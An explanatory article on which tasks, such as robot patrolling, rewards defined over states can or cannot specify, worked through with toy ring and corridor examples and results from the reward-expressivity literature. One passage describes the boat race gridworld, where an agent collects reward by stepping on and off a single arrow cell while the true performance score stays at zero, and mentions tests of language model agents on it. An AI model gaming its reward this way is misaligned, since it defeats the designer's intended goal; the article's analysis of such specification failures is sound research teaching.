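# Goals that depend on history: why rewards over states cannot specify tasks such as patrolling, and how memory and human judgement can

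## States, histories and rewards: the background

Reinforcement learning is the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent, such as a robot or a program, learns how to act from numerical rewards. The designer chooses the rewards, and the agent searches for whatever behaviour collects the most reward over time. This works only if the rewards single out the behaviour the designer had in mind, and for some tasks it is unclear whether any reward of a given kind can do that. The main examples are tasks that require repeatedly doing things in a certain order.

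A simple way to reward a robot is to assign a number to each place and give the robot that number whenever it is there. For a delivery robot the choice is easy, with 1 at the loading dock and 0 everywhere else. For a guard robot that has to walk the perimeter of a building, there is no obvious choice, because no spot along the fence is a better place to be than the next. The robot's location also doesn't show how well it is patrolling, since a robot at the north gate may be halfway through a perfect round or may have stood there all night. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Probabilistic Reward Machines* (Lin and Zhang, 2025) uses nearly the same example, a robot patrolling an industrial park. Its performance is judged by how thoroughly and regularly it covers the different zones, which depends on the whole patrol and not just on the current state and action.

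### The decision process

The standard model is the Markov decision process. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning (2018), describes it as a loop. At each time step the agent receives the state, a description of its present situation, and chooses an action. The environment then produces a reward, always a single number, and a new state. The process is finite if it has finitely many states, actions and rewards. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions that may end or go on for ever. The history is everything the agent has observed and done so far.

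A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions. The most general policies can use the whole history. A memoryless policy uses only the current state, and a finite-memory policy uses the current state plus a bounded record of the past, such as the direction of the last move. A policy is deterministic if the same input always leads to the same action, and stochastic if the agent draws its action at random with fixed probabilities.

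To compare policies one needs a single score for a whole trajectory. This is the return, the sum of the rewards with later ones counted for less. If the reward depends only on the state, and the agent passes through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, then

return = R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + γ³R(s₃) + …

where γ, the discount factor, is a number from 0 up to but not including 1. Without it, a robot that never stops could collect an infinite total, and infinite totals are no use for comparison. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 at every step for ever comes to 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Where chance plays a part, the agent maximises the expected return, the average over possible trajectories weighted by their probabilities. A policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected return from any state.

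A state is "Markov" if it and the current action determine the probabilities of what comes next, regardless of how the agent got there. Sutton and Barto stress that this condition restricts what can count as a state, not which decision problems the model can handle. If something in the past still matters, the designer should include it in the state, which they say may contain memory of past sensations. A state may also contain very little. In one of their examples, a robot that collects empty cans in an office has just two states, high and low battery charge, and its location is left out. The designer chooses what the state includes. People who argue about what rewards can do sometimes misunderstand each other because one uses "state" to mean the robot's position and the other uses it to mean the entire situation, including the past.

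### What a reward may depend on

Four kinds of reward come up in the literature. They differ in what the designer allows the number to depend on:

- R(s) depends only on the state the agent is in. The guard earns a point for being at the north gate. This is a state reward.
- R(s,a) depends on the state and the action. The guard earns a point for setting off clockwise from the north gate.
- R(s,a,s′) depends also on the state that follows. The guard earns a point for setting off from the north gate and actually reaching the east gate, which is a different thing if a door on the way is sometimes locked.
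- R(history) may depend on everything so far. The guard earns a point for reaching the north gate if it has passed every other gate since its last visit.

*On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) counts the first three as Markov rewards, since each depends only on the current step. The fourth is a history-based, or non-Markovian, reward. Lin and Zhang trace its formal model to Bacchus, Boutilier and Grove (1996). The model is a Markov decision process, except that the reward depends on the history of states and actions.

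A reward of the form R(s,a) can give different amounts for two actions in the same state, which R(s) cannot. Moving from R(s,a) to R(s,a,s′) adds less, because an agent that maximises expected return responds only to averages. Averaging R(s,a,s′) over the possible next states, weighted by their probabilities, gives a reward of the form R(s,a) with the same expected return for every policy in that environment. If each action in a given state has only one possible next state, the two forms are equivalent without any averaging.

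A history-based reward is much more flexible. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) shows how to construct one. If u(h) is the score a supervisor would give to the whole history h, the reward for each new step is the change in that score, u(after the step) − u(before it). Without discounting, these rewards add up to the final score minus the starting score, whatever the supervisor cares about. Computing them generally requires a complete record of the past, which a bounded agent or observer may not have. Abel and colleagues raise a related worry about learning, because the number of possible histories grows very rapidly with their length. They also give two plainer reasons for studying Markov rewards first: other disciplines treat reward as the immediate worth of a state of affairs, and Markov rewards are the norm in the field.

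### Memory adds nothing under a Markov reward

For the guard robot, the most important theorem about these processes is that every finite Markov decision process with a Markov reward and a discount factor below 1 has an optimal policy that is both deterministic and memoryless. Szepesvári (2023) proves in *Markov Decision Processes* that this policy does at least as well as any other, including those that depend on history, and Schäffeler and Abdulaziz (2025) give a machine-checked proof in *Markov Decision Processes with Rewards*.

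Movement and rewards from a state s onwards depend only on s and on later actions, so the best return still obtainable from s, written v\*(s), is the same whatever the agent did before. Even a policy with memory must take some first action a, earn R(s,a) and land in some next state s′, and from there it cannot do better than v\*(s′). So no policy can beat the largest value, over the available actions, of R(s,a) + γ × (expected v\*(s′)). If the agent picks one action in each state that attains this largest value and takes it on every visit, its policy is deterministic and memoryless. This policy also achieves v\* in every state. Its shortfall in any state is at most γ times the expected shortfall in the next state, so its largest shortfall is at most γ times itself. Because γ is less than 1, that shortfall must be zero.

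The lecture notes *The Fundamental Theorem* use a different argument, based on what could be called discounted visit counts. The count for a state and an action is the sum, over times t = 0, 1, 2 and so on, of γᵗ times the probability that the agent is in that state and chooses that action at time t. The expected return depends on the policy only through these counts, because it is the sum of each count times the reward for that state and action. For any policy with memory and a given starting point, there is a memoryless policy with exactly the same counts. In each state, this policy picks actions at random in proportion to the counts, and a different starting point may require a different policy. Every Markov reward therefore gives the two policies the same expected return, even if one makes orderly rounds and the other wanders.

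Under the theorem, a policy with memory can be optimal, since ties are common, but it can never have a higher expected return than every memoryless policy. This matters if the designer wants the acceptable behaviour to be strictly optimal, meaning that its expected return is higher than that of every behaviour outside the acceptable set. The theorem does not apply when the reward depends on the history, because the best return still obtainable from a state may then depend on how the agent got there.

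### The reward hypothesis

The practice of specifying tasks by rewards rests on a general claim called the reward hypothesis. It holds that we can well think of "all of what we mean by goals and purposes", in Sutton and Barto's words, as maximizing the expected total of a single number, the reward. Sources differ on who proposed it. Bowling and colleagues attribute it to Richard Sutton, in 2004. The historical notes in Sutton and Barto's book say that Michael Littman suggested it. Abel, Precup and colleagues, in a summary of their 2021 work for DeepMind's website, credit both Sutton and Littman.

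Sutton and Barto concede that the idea may at first seem limiting, but they defend it with examples. Researchers have taught a robot to walk with a reward proportional to its forward motion. The reward for escaping a maze can be −1 for every time step until the exit, and for chess it can be +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. In each case, a number attached to the current step is enough. They also advise that the reward should convey what the designer wants achieved, not how to achieve it. A chess program rewarded for capturing pieces might learn to capture pieces and lose the game. This advice is sound for chess but hard to apply to a patrol, where the goal is itself a way of moving around an area.

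The hypothesis doesn't specify what the reward may depend on. It is a much weaker claim, and so more plausible, if the reward can depend on history than if it can depend only on the current state. Bowling and colleagues give conditions under which a Markov reward is enough to express a goal. The hypothesis is still disputed. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) argues that the field should relax it, along with two other assumptions.

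### Two small worlds

Two toy patrols are small enough that every claim about them can be checked by hand. Both are deterministic and have a discount factor of 0.9.

The ring has four posts, A, B, C and D, in clockwise order around a building. At each step, the robot can stay, move one post clockwise or move one post counterclockwise. It starts at A, and its task is to keep going round, one post per step. The designer may require clockwise rounds or accept either direction, as long as the robot never reverses.

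The corridor has three cells in a row, L, M and R, and the moves are stay, left and right. A move into an end wall leaves the robot where it is. It starts at L, and its task is to walk from end to end and back without stopping: L, M, R, M, L, M, R, M and so on. (The letter R on its own always means the right-hand cell, and R followed by brackets means a reward.)

With a state reward, the return of a clockwise patrol of the ring is

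R(A) + 0.9 R(B) + 0.81 R(C) + 0.729 R(D) + 0.6561 R(A) + …

and the designer's whole task is to choose the four numbers R(A), R(B), R(C) and R(D). Only the differences between them matter. As one of Sutton and Barto's exercises asks the reader to prove, adding the same constant to every reward in a task that never ends shifts the value of every state by the same amount, here ten times the constant, and so leaves the comparison between policies as it was.

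The other kinds of reward give the designer more numbers to choose:

| | Ring | Corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers to choose for R(s) | 4 | 3 |
| Numbers to choose for R(s,a) | 12 | 9 |
| Possible histories after ten moves | 59,049 | 59,049 |
| Deterministic memoryless policies | 81 | 27 |

The table has no row for R(s,a,s′) because each move has only one possible outcome, which makes it equivalent to R(s,a). The third row is 3¹⁰ because there is one history for each sequence of ten moves, and a fully general history-based reward could assign a different number to each. The last row counts the policies that fix one of three moves for every position, which number 3⁴ in the ring and 3³ in the corridor. By the theorem, at least one of these policies is optimal whatever Markov reward the designer picks.

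In both worlds the state is only the robot's position. This is enough to predict movement, since a clockwise move from B leads to C regardless of what came before. But it may not be enough to judge a patrol, because a robot at M may have come from L or from R, and its position doesn't show which. The designer could have included the previous cell in the state, and a reward on states would then depend on a little of the past. Leaving it out is a choice about how to describe the corridor, and every result about state rewards in these two worlds depends on that choice.

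## Why a reward for places does not produce a patrol

### Rewarding the posts

Suppose the designer of the ring wants clockwise rounds and starts with the simplest state reward, 1 at every post. A robot that circles clockwise earns 1 at every step, for a return of 10. A robot that stands at A for ever or wanders at random gets the same return, so maximising this reward doesn't favour the patrol over either alternative.

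Making one post more valuable makes standing there more rewarding than patrolling. With a reward of 2 at A and 1 elsewhere, standing at A returns 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. A patrol starting from A earns 1 at every step, which comes to 10, plus an extra 1 on every fourth step, when the robot is at A. The extra rewards add up to 1 + 0.9⁴ + 0.9⁸ + … = 1/(1 − 0.6561), or about 2.9, so the patrol returns about 12.9.

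No other choice of numbers works either. The return of the clockwise patrol from A is

[R(A) + 0.9 R(B) + 0.81 R(C) + 0.729 R(D)] / (1 − 0.6561)

which is ten times a weighted average of the four rewards, with weights of about 29, 26, 24 and 21 per cent. An average can't be higher than the largest number in it, and a robot that stands at the best post earns that largest number at every step.

The same is true if the robot does not start at the best post. For any route on a map with finitely many places, let P be the place on the route with the highest reward. Suppose a second robot follows the same route until it first reaches P, then stays there. The two robots earn the same until then. Afterwards the second earns R(P) at every step and the first earns at most R(P), so stopping is at least as good as completing the route, whatever the discount factor. Where the robot can stay put, a patrol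 may therefore tie for the best return under a state reward, but it can never be strictly optimal.

On the ring, a robot that keeps circling passes all four posts, so it gets the same return as the robot that stopped only if all four rewards are equal. Every behaviour then has the same return, so a state reward that makes the patrol optimal makes every other behaviour optimal too.

Forbidding the robot to stand still doesn't help. Every move then takes it from A or C to B or D, or the reverse, and A and C are each next to both B and D. The robot can therefore shuttle between the better of A and C and the better of B and D, earning at least as much as it would by circling.

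A state reward fails here because it depends only on positions, while a patrol consists of movements. The failure is not due to a lack of memory, since "move clockwise at every post" is one of the 81 deterministic memoryless policies on the ring, and a robot with no record of the past can follow it.

### Rewarding the moves

The obvious fix is a reward of the form R(s,a) that gives the robot 1 for each clockwise step and 0 for anything else. The patrol then has a return of 10. Under any other behaviour, the robot stays or moves counterclockwise for the first time at some time t. It loses 0.9ᵗ at that step and can't make up the loss later, because no step gives more than 1. The patrol is therefore strictly optimal, although the margin can be tiny. A robot that patrols perfectly except for one pause at time 50 loses only about 0.005.

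The same method works beyond the ring, and Skalse and Abate (2024) give a general version in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*. The designer lists the right action for every state, then sets the reward to 0 for the listed actions and −1 for all others. Only a robot that follows the list avoids every penalty, so a designer can make any deterministic memoryless policy optimal. Skalse and Abate call the problem of expressing a task "rather trivial" if the task is just a policy of this kind.

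The designer still has to reward the right moves. Suppose the robot earns 1 only for the step from A to B, which is meant to make it go all the way round before earning again. The robot can earn more by stepping back and forth between A and B, which returns 1/(1 − 0.81), or about 5.3, while circling returns about 2.9.

The boat race environment in *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Leike and colleagues, contains a similar mistake on purpose. Each grid world in the paper has a reward function and a separate, hidden performance function that measures what the designer wanted. In the boat race, a track of eight cells runs around a wall, and every second cell has an arrow pointing clockwise. The agent earns 3 points for entering an arrow cell in the direction of the arrow and loses 1 at every step. The hidden performance score rises with each clockwise move and falls with each counterclockwise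 one. As *Traversing the solution space of neural networks with Hessian Null Space Continuation* (2026) explains, the agent can step on and off a single arrow cell and collect the 3 points repeatedly while the hidden score stays at zero.

With these numbers, the two behaviours earn the same total reward, whatever the discount factor. An agent doing laps from a corner enters an arrow cell on every second step, so its rewards are 2, −1, 2, −1 and so on. An agent that steps on and off one arrow cell receives the same rewards in the same order. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives a language model the same board and rewards and instructs it to maximise reward over 20 steps, in which either behaviour earns 10 points. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tests language model agents on the boat race.

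In the boat race, the designer gave the agent the wrong Markov reward for a task that a Markov reward can specify. The hidden score depends only on the current move, so it is itself a Markov reward, and an agent trained on it would do best by completing laps.

A more serious objection to rewarding moves is that the reward specifies the behaviour but not its purpose. Suppose the door between C and D jams. If the reward is R(s,a), the robot earns its point for choosing the clockwise move, even if the move fails. It can walk from A to C, push against the door for ever and still collect the full 10.

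The designer could reward only completed steps, using R(s,a,s′), but this hardly helps. The four posts now form a line, D, A, B, C, and a sensible guard would walk up and down it, which gives a return of about 5.3 when starting from A towards C. The robot gets a higher return, 1 + 0.9/(1 − 0.81) or about 5.7, by going to C and then shuttling between C and B, so this reward favours guarding two posts over guarding four. Presumably the designer wanted no post to go unwatched for long, but the reward does not reflect that.

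A designer who knew about the jammed door could write a different reward, but this requires knowing the building in advance. Abel and colleagues prove that the difficulty is general. For some tasks, a Markov reward can express the task in each of several environments separately, but no single reward can express it in all of them. Skalse and Abate similarly object that constructing a reward tailored to one environment takes detailed knowledge of that environment, and that the reward no longer produces the intended behaviour in a different one.

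How much this matters depends on the job. Rewarding the route does little harm if the building never changes and the route is exactly what the designer wants. The robot may also still have plenty to learn, since a designer can know where a legged robot should walk without knowing how it should move its legs. On the ring, though, "move clockwise" is a single command, so anyone who can fill in the table of rewards could have programmed the robot directly with the same four entries.

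### Either direction, without turning back

Now suppose the designer doesn't mind which way the robot goes round, as long as it never reverses. Going clockwise for ever and going counterclockwise for ever are both acceptable, and each is easy to reward on its own. It is harder to allow both without also allowing mixtures of them.

A reward of 1 for every move in either direction and 0 for staying does not single out patrolling. Standing still returns 0 and both circuits return 10, but so does moving back and forth between A and B. Of the 81 deterministic memoryless policies, 16 never stay, and all 16 are optimal under this reward. Two of them are the circuits. The other 14 prescribe clockwise moves at some posts and counterclockwise moves at others, so the robot ends up moving back and forth between two neighbouring posts forever.

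No cleverer Markov reward avoids this. Suppose some reward makes both circuits optimal from A. The clockwise circuit passes through every post, and what the robot does from each post onwards must be optimal too, since otherwise it could switch to something better there and raise its total. So moving clockwise is a best move at every post. By the same reasoning, moving counterclockwise is also a best move at every post. Writing v(A) and v(B) for the best returns obtainable from A and B, and taking the clockwise move at A and the counterclockwise move at B, we have

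v(A) = R(A, clockwise) + 0.9 v(B)

v(B) = R(B, counterclockwise) + 0.9 v(A)

Putting the second equation into the first gives

v(A) = [R(A, clockwise) + 0.9 R(B, counterclockwise)] / (1 − 0.81)

and the right-hand side is exactly the return of a robot that dithers between A and B. So dithering is optimal whenever both circuits are.

Letting one direction earn more than the other, while requiring both to earn more than any behaviour with a reversal, also fails. Suppose clockwise circling earns more. Then a robot that makes one counterclockwise lap back to A and circles clockwise from then on will earn more than a robot that circles counterclockwise forever, because their first laps are the same and the clockwise circling that follows earns more. But the first robot has reversed, so an unacceptable behaviour earns more than an acceptable one.

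Abel and colleagues use nearly the same task as a simple example of what Markov rewards cannot express. Their agent's state is its coordinates on a grid, and its task is to always move in the same direction, whichever of the four it chooses. Skalse and Abate also use this example and give the general reason: any policy that mixes the actions of two optimal policies must also be optimal.

The designer can avoid the difficulty by picking a direction, which makes the task one that a reward for moves can specify. This is fine if the choice is arbitrary, but it forbids something harmless only because the reward can't allow for it.

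### The corridor

To patrol the corridor, a robot in the middle cell, M, must go right if it has just come from L and left if it has just come from R. A deterministic memoryless policy makes the same move every time the robot is at M. If that move is stay or left, a robot starting at L never reaches R. If it is right, the robot can reach R, but it goes right again whenever it returns to M, so it never gets back to L. None of the 27 deterministic memoryless policies therefore patrols the corridor.

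By the theorem about memory from the previous section, the patrol can therefore at best tie under a Markov reward. In the corridor one can also see this directly. From M, every trip to an end and back takes two steps. Let x be the value of a trip to L and back, counted from M:

x = R(M, left) + 0.9 R(L, right)

and let y be the same for R:

y = R(M, right) + 0.9 R(R, left)

A robot that only ever visits L from M returns x/0.19, and one that only ever visits R returns y/0.19. A patrolling robot that has just arrived at M from L alternates the two trips, starting with R, and returns

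(y + 0.81x) / 0.3439

Since 0.3439 = 0.19 × 1.81, the patrol's return is a weighted average of the two half-patrols' returns, with a weight of about 55 per cent on the trips to R and 45 per cent on the trips to L. If x = y, all three returns are equal. Otherwise, one of the half-patrols earns a higher return than the patrol.

For example, the designer might give a reward of 1 for arriving at either end from M and no reward for anything else. The patrol then has a return of 0.9/0.19, or about 4.7, but a robot that walks back and forth between L and M and never visits R has the same return. If the reward for arriving at R is made slightly larger, the best behaviour is to shuttle between M and R, so the robot still doesn't visit both ends.

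A memoryless robot can still cover the corridor if it acts at random. At each end it steps inwards, and at M it flips a coin. Let E be the expected number of steps from L to R. The robot takes one step to reach M. With probability ½ its next step takes it to R, and with probability ½ it is back at L and has to start again. So

E = 2 + ½E

and E = 4, compared with 2 for a robot that remembers where it came from. Biasing the coin doesn't help. If the robot goes right with probability p, the trip to R takes 2/p steps on average and the trip back takes 2/(1 − p), and the total is smallest when p = ½.

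The longer the corridor, the more times longer a coin-flipping robot takes to cross it than a robot with one bit of memory. In a corridor of n steps, with a fair coin flip at every inner cell, let d(k) be the expected number of steps the robot needs to get from the cell k steps from L to the next cell along. At the left end, d(0) = 1. From any inner cell, the robot steps the wrong way half the time and then has to return to that cell and try again, so d(k) = 1 + ½[d(k − 1) + d(k)], which simplifies to d(k) = d(k − 1) + 2. The values are 1, 3, 5, 7 and so on, and the first n of them add up to n², the expected number of steps to cross the corridor. In a corridor of 100 steps, the coin-flipping robot needs 10,000 steps on average, while a robot with one bit of memory needs 100.

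The designer also cannot use a Markov reward to make flipping the coin the only optimal policy. Any reward that makes the coin-flipping policy optimal makes both moves at M equally good, so always going left and always going right are also optimal. Skalse and Abate make the same point with rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing each of the three with equal probability the only optimal policy.

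The two worlds therefore contain three grades of failure. The table takes the state to be the robot's position.

| Task | Can a state reward make it strictly optimal? | Can any Markov reward? | Can a deterministic memoryless policy carry it out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ring, clockwise | no | yes | yes |
| Ring, either direction, no reversals | no | no | yes |
| Corridor, end to end | no | no | no |

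The answers in the last two columns of the second row differ because the robot can follow either circuit without memory, but no Markov reward can pick out the two circuits together. A reward with a memory of the robot's last direction would be enough for this task, and the robot could remain memoryless. In the corridor, both the reward and the robot need memory.

### Putting the past into the state

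The designer can solve this problem by adding the missing fact to the state. If the corridor's state includes the last end touched, M splits into two states, M-after-L and M-after-R, making four states in all. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for going right at L and at M-after-L, and for going left at R and at M-after-R. The patrol has a return of 10 and any other behaviour has a lower return, by the same argument as for clockwise steps on the ring. A reward can also express the two-way task on the ring if the state includes the robot's last direction.

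Even the argument against state rewards fails if the ring's state includes the previous post. The designer can then give a reward of 1 for being at a post after just arriving there clockwise. A robot that stops earns nothing one step later, because its previous post is now the same as its current one. The argument assumed that the robot could stay in the best state by stopping at the best post, but here stopping changes the state. In the corridor, the state must include the previous two cells for a state reward to work.

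The reply is correct. Every "no" in the table depends on how the state is described, and for each one there is a richer description that turns it into a "yes". Abel and colleagues explicitly assume that the designer receives an environment whose states and actions are already fixed, and they ask which tasks a Markov reward can express there. *Bridging Deep Reinforcement Learning and Motion Planning for Model-Free Navigation* (2025) proves that a reward used in robot navigation is non-Markovian in the original state space but becomes Markovian once the state also includes one remembered quantity.

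Robotics papers often use patrolling to motivate rewards that depend on history, as Lin and Zhang do with their industrial park, but they don't always say what the claim is relative to. In *Model-free Reinforcement Learning for Spatiotemporal Tasks using Symbolic Automata*, Balakrishnan, Jakšić and colleagues (2023) list patrolling, by which they mean repeatedly visiting regions over a finite period, among the behaviours they call "inherently non-Markovian". Their simplest example is a robot that should visit one region and then another, where a reward that draws it towards the right region must depend on whether it has already visited the first.

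"Inherently" is too strong, since their own remedy is to enlarge the state. A patrol needs memory when its route passes through the same place twice and leaves it in different directions. In one of their experiments, though, an agent has to visit two cells of a 4 × 4 grid as often as possible within a time limit. The cells touch at a corner and the agent can move diagonally. Its moves go astray in 10 per cent of cases, but if they never did, it could shuttle between the cells without remembering anything. The task is therefore more like clockwise rounds on the ring than like the corridor.

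In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (2026), a robot must go to a coffee machine and then to an office. The paper calls the reward non-Markovian because the robot's position on the grid alone cannot determine it. In the worked example, the robot is in the same cell twice, and it has to go left to the coffee machine the first time and down towards the office the second. This cell corresponds to M in the corridor. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) has a robot patrol four rooms in a fixed order, with the reward coming from a reward machine, a small automaton that tracks the robot's progress. *BOIL* (2026) defines the problem as keeping certain points of a graph patrolled at all times, and its score depends on how the agents' coverage is spread over those points rather than on the sum of a reward for each place.

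A richer state can also deal with the jammed door. Suppose the state of the ring includes the number of steps since the robot last visited each post, counted up to ten. Posts it has never visited are set at ten. At every step the robot loses the sum of these four numbers. On the open ring, a circling robot soon has the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 3 at every step, for a loss of 6. No behaviour can do better, because the robot visits only one post at a time. The only way to keep the loss as low as possible from the start is to keep circling in one direction, and either direction will do. This reward therefore expresses the two-way task without any term for direction.

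When the door between C and D jams, a robot that shuttles between B and C soon loses 0 + 1 + 10 + 10 = 21 at every step, while one that walks up and down all four posts loses between 6 and 8. The same state reward now favours the sensible patrol in both buildings. However, this requires a much larger state space, with up to 4 × 10³ = 4,000 states instead of the four needed for position alone, and the designer has to know beforehand that the time since each visit matters.

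## Which goals a Markov reward can express

The ring and the corridor show that a Markov reward can fail, but not how often it fails or what the failures have in common. The general results depend on what one takes a task to be. Abel and colleagues separate two steps that designers often run together. A designer, Alice, first settles what she wants, and then looks for a reward that makes a learning agent, Bob, pursue it. Alice's wish can take three forms:

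- A set of acceptable policies. Alice sorts the deterministic memoryless policies into good and bad. A reward expresses the task if all the good policies tie for the highest return from the start state and every bad one falls short. In a looser version, the good policies may differ in return as long as each beats every bad one.
- An ordering of policies. Alice can call some policies great, some good and some terrible, and leave others unranked. The returns must come out in the same order.
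- An ordering of trajectories. Alice ranks sequences of a fixed number of steps, and the discounted returns over those steps must match her ranking.

For each form, Abel and colleagues prove that there is at least one environment and one task that no Markov reward can express. One small example covers all three. Bob passes through two states, each with the same two buttons, and Alice wants him to press a different button in each. She doesn't mind which button goes with which state. As with the two circuits of the ring, any reward that makes both acceptable policies optimal also makes their mixtures optimal, and here the mixtures press the same button in both states. For trajectories, the two good sequences together contain the same steps, at the same times, as the two bad ones. The two pairs therefore have the same total return, so the good sequences can't both have higher returns than the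 bad ones.

Some environments have no such task. In a world with one state, a policy is just a choice of action, and Alice can reward any set of actions she likes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) restates the 2021 theorem too broadly, as if it held for every finite environment. That broader claim is false for this one-state world.

The corridor patrol lies outside the first two forms altogether. They sort or rank deterministic memoryless policies, and none of the corridor's 27 policies of that kind is a patrol, so Alice has no way of even naming it. She can name it as a trajectory. One round, L, M, R, M, L, takes four moves, and a Markov reward can place it above every other sequence of four moves: 2 for moving left from R, 1 for moving left from M and 0 for everything else will do. With a fifth move this becomes impossible. As before, let x be the value of a trip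 from M to L and back, and y the value of a trip from M to R and back. The patrol visits R first, so its return over five moves is

R(L, right) + 0.9y + 0.729x

It needs x > y to beat a robot that makes both trips to R, and y > x to beat one that makes both trips to L.

### Finding a reward, or showing that none exists

Abel and colleagues also give a procedure that takes a task and an environment and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. A policy's expected return is the sum of the rewards, each multiplied by the policy's discounted visit count. The policy and the environment determine these counts, so the requirement that one policy beat another is a linear inequality in the unknown rewards. Linear programming, a standard method for such problems, then finds the rewards that satisfy all the inequalities with the largest margin. If that margin is zero, no reward works.

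For a set of acceptable policies, the program only has to compare the good policies with the bad ones that differ from some good policy in a single state. This is enough because a policy that isn't optimal can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it is, and a path of improvements from a bad policy to a good one must pass through one of these neighbours. To make clockwise rounds of the ring strictly optimal, the program only has to check 8 neighbours instead of all 80 other policies.

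By the same reasoning, if a set is expressible, it must be possible to get from any member to any other by single changes without leaving the set. The clockwise and counterclockwise circuits differ at all four posts, so the pair is not expressible, even under the looser criterion.

The procedure runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the input. But the input includes the task, and an ordering of policies can be enormous. With three actions and 20 states, there are about 3.5 billion deterministic memoryless policies to rank. Alice must also know how the environment responds to each action, and the rewards must be free to take any value. If she can only use 0 and 1, for example, finding a reward for an ordering becomes NP-hard, so probably no method is fast in every case.

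Abel and colleagues estimated how common inexpressible tasks are by running the procedure on 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested. By default, the worlds had four states and three actions, the same as the ring, with a discount factor of 0.95, and each set contained two good policies. Under nearly all conditions, some of the sets were inexpressible. The fraction that a reward could express fell as the sets grew and as the good policies became less alike, and it was higher under the looser criterion. They caution that these trends may not hold in other environments.

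A calculation by hand shows that the strict criterion is demanding. With four states and three actions, there are 81 policies and 3,240 pairs of policies. If every policy has some chance of visiting every state, a reward can make exactly two policies optimal only if they differ in a single state, because otherwise mixtures of the two would also be optimal. Only 324 pairs, or one in ten, meet this condition.

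In a second experiment, the agent had to cross a small grid with a goal in one cell and a fire in another, and 35 per cent of its moves slipped sideways. Alice's two acceptable policies were extremely cautious. Next to the fire, the agent had to choose a safe move and rely on slips to make progress. The researchers trained agents with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state, for 250 episodes of ten steps, and repeated this 50 times. With the reward from the procedure, the agents quickly learned an acceptable policy. With the usual reward of +1 for the goal and −1 for the fire, they came close to the acceptable policies but did not match them. Abel and colleagues acknowledge that this is unsurprising, because the designed reward already contains so much knowledge of the answer.

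### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate hold that a reward expresses a task only if it ranks all policies in the order the designer would. This is a stricter test than ranking the best policy first. They argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex environment, so the designer has to care how the reward ranks the imperfect policies that training might produce.

On the ring, for example, a reward of 1 for each clockwise step makes the clockwise patrol strictly optimal. But a robot that walks from A to D and then stands there for ever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71, while one that keeps circling anticlockwise earns 0. Most designers would prefer the second robot. If training stops short of the best policy, this reward may produce a robot that stands still at D.

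One objection to the requirement is that few designers have an opinion about every pair of policies. Failing this test is also weaker evidence against Markov rewards, because a Markov reward may still have the right optimum. Even so, the test gives informative results about three kinds of task.

Skalse and Abate prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on the expected returns of several rewards only if the ranking is equivalent to ordering policies by a weighted sum of those returns. Every expected return is linear in the visit counts, so a return that depends on the counts only through the other returns must be linear in those returns. Except in degenerate cases, a single Markov reward therefore cannot express maximising the worst of several returns, putting one return strictly before another, or maximising one while keeping another above a threshold.

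In the corridor, one reward could count arrivals at L and another arrivals at R. The discounted totals show what a weighted sum misses:

| Behaviour, starting at L | Arrivals at L | Arrivals at R | Worse-served end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Back and forth between L and M | 4.7 | 0 | 0 |
| To M, then back and forth between M and R | 0 | 4.7 | 0 |
| Patrol from end to end | 2.1 | 2.6 | 2.1 |
| Coin flip at M (expected) | 2.4 | 2.4 | 2.4 |

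Whatever the weights, one of the two half-patrols does at least as well as the patrol. Scoring each behaviour by the end it serves worse ranks the patrol above both half-patrols, but it also ranks the coin-flipping robot above the patrol, because expected totals do not reflect the order of the visits. A second reward can therefore specify balance between the two ends, but a robot can achieve that balance without patrolling.

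Markov rewards also limit the attitudes to risk that a designer can express. Suppose a designer prefers a certain return of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, although the gamble is worth 5.5 on average. Economists represent such caution by a curve that flattens out as the return grows. With the square root, the certain 5 is worth about 2.24 and the gamble about 1.66. Skalse and Abate show that when the discount factor is at least 0.5, no new Markov reward can make the return equal to the square root of the old one. If two Markov rewards rank all trajectories in the same order, one return is the other multiplied by a positive constant, plus another constant, so both rewards lead to the same choices between gambles.

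The theorem covers all conceivable sequences of states and actions, including those that are impossible in the environment. If only possible sequences count, a designer who knows the environment in detail can sometimes find a suitable reward, for instance when the environment branches like a tree and never returns to an earlier state.

Their third class, which they call modal tasks, depends on what the agent could do as well as what it does. One example is the instruction to always be able to return to the start. A guard can obey it without ever going back, but must not step through a door that locks behind it. For any given building, an ordinary Markov reward can express this by penalising entry to any place with no way back. But no single reward does so for all buildings, and writing one for a particular building requires working out beforehand where those places are.

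Unlike the corridor patrol, a modal task doesn't become easier if the state records more of the past, because the guard needs to know about the door, not its own route. Skalse and Abate sketch a remedy but do not test it. The agent would learn, alongside its main task, how well it could get back to the start from each state, and the reward would use that estimate.

### Conditions on preferences

A separate line of work starts from preferences between outcomes and asks which of them a sum of rewards can represent. It builds on a theorem by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. In the version that Bowling and colleagues use, the outcomes are finite histories, and the designer compares gambles over them. The theorem has four conditions:

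- Completeness: for any two gambles, the designer prefers one or is indifferent.
- Transitivity: anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, then a coin that yields A on heads and C on tails is better than the same coin with B in place of A.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B better than C, there are some odds at which a gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.

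A designer's preferences meet all four conditions if and only if each history can be given a number, its utility, such that the designer always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. These utilities belong to whole histories, so they yield only a history-based reward, and a Markov reward requires something more.

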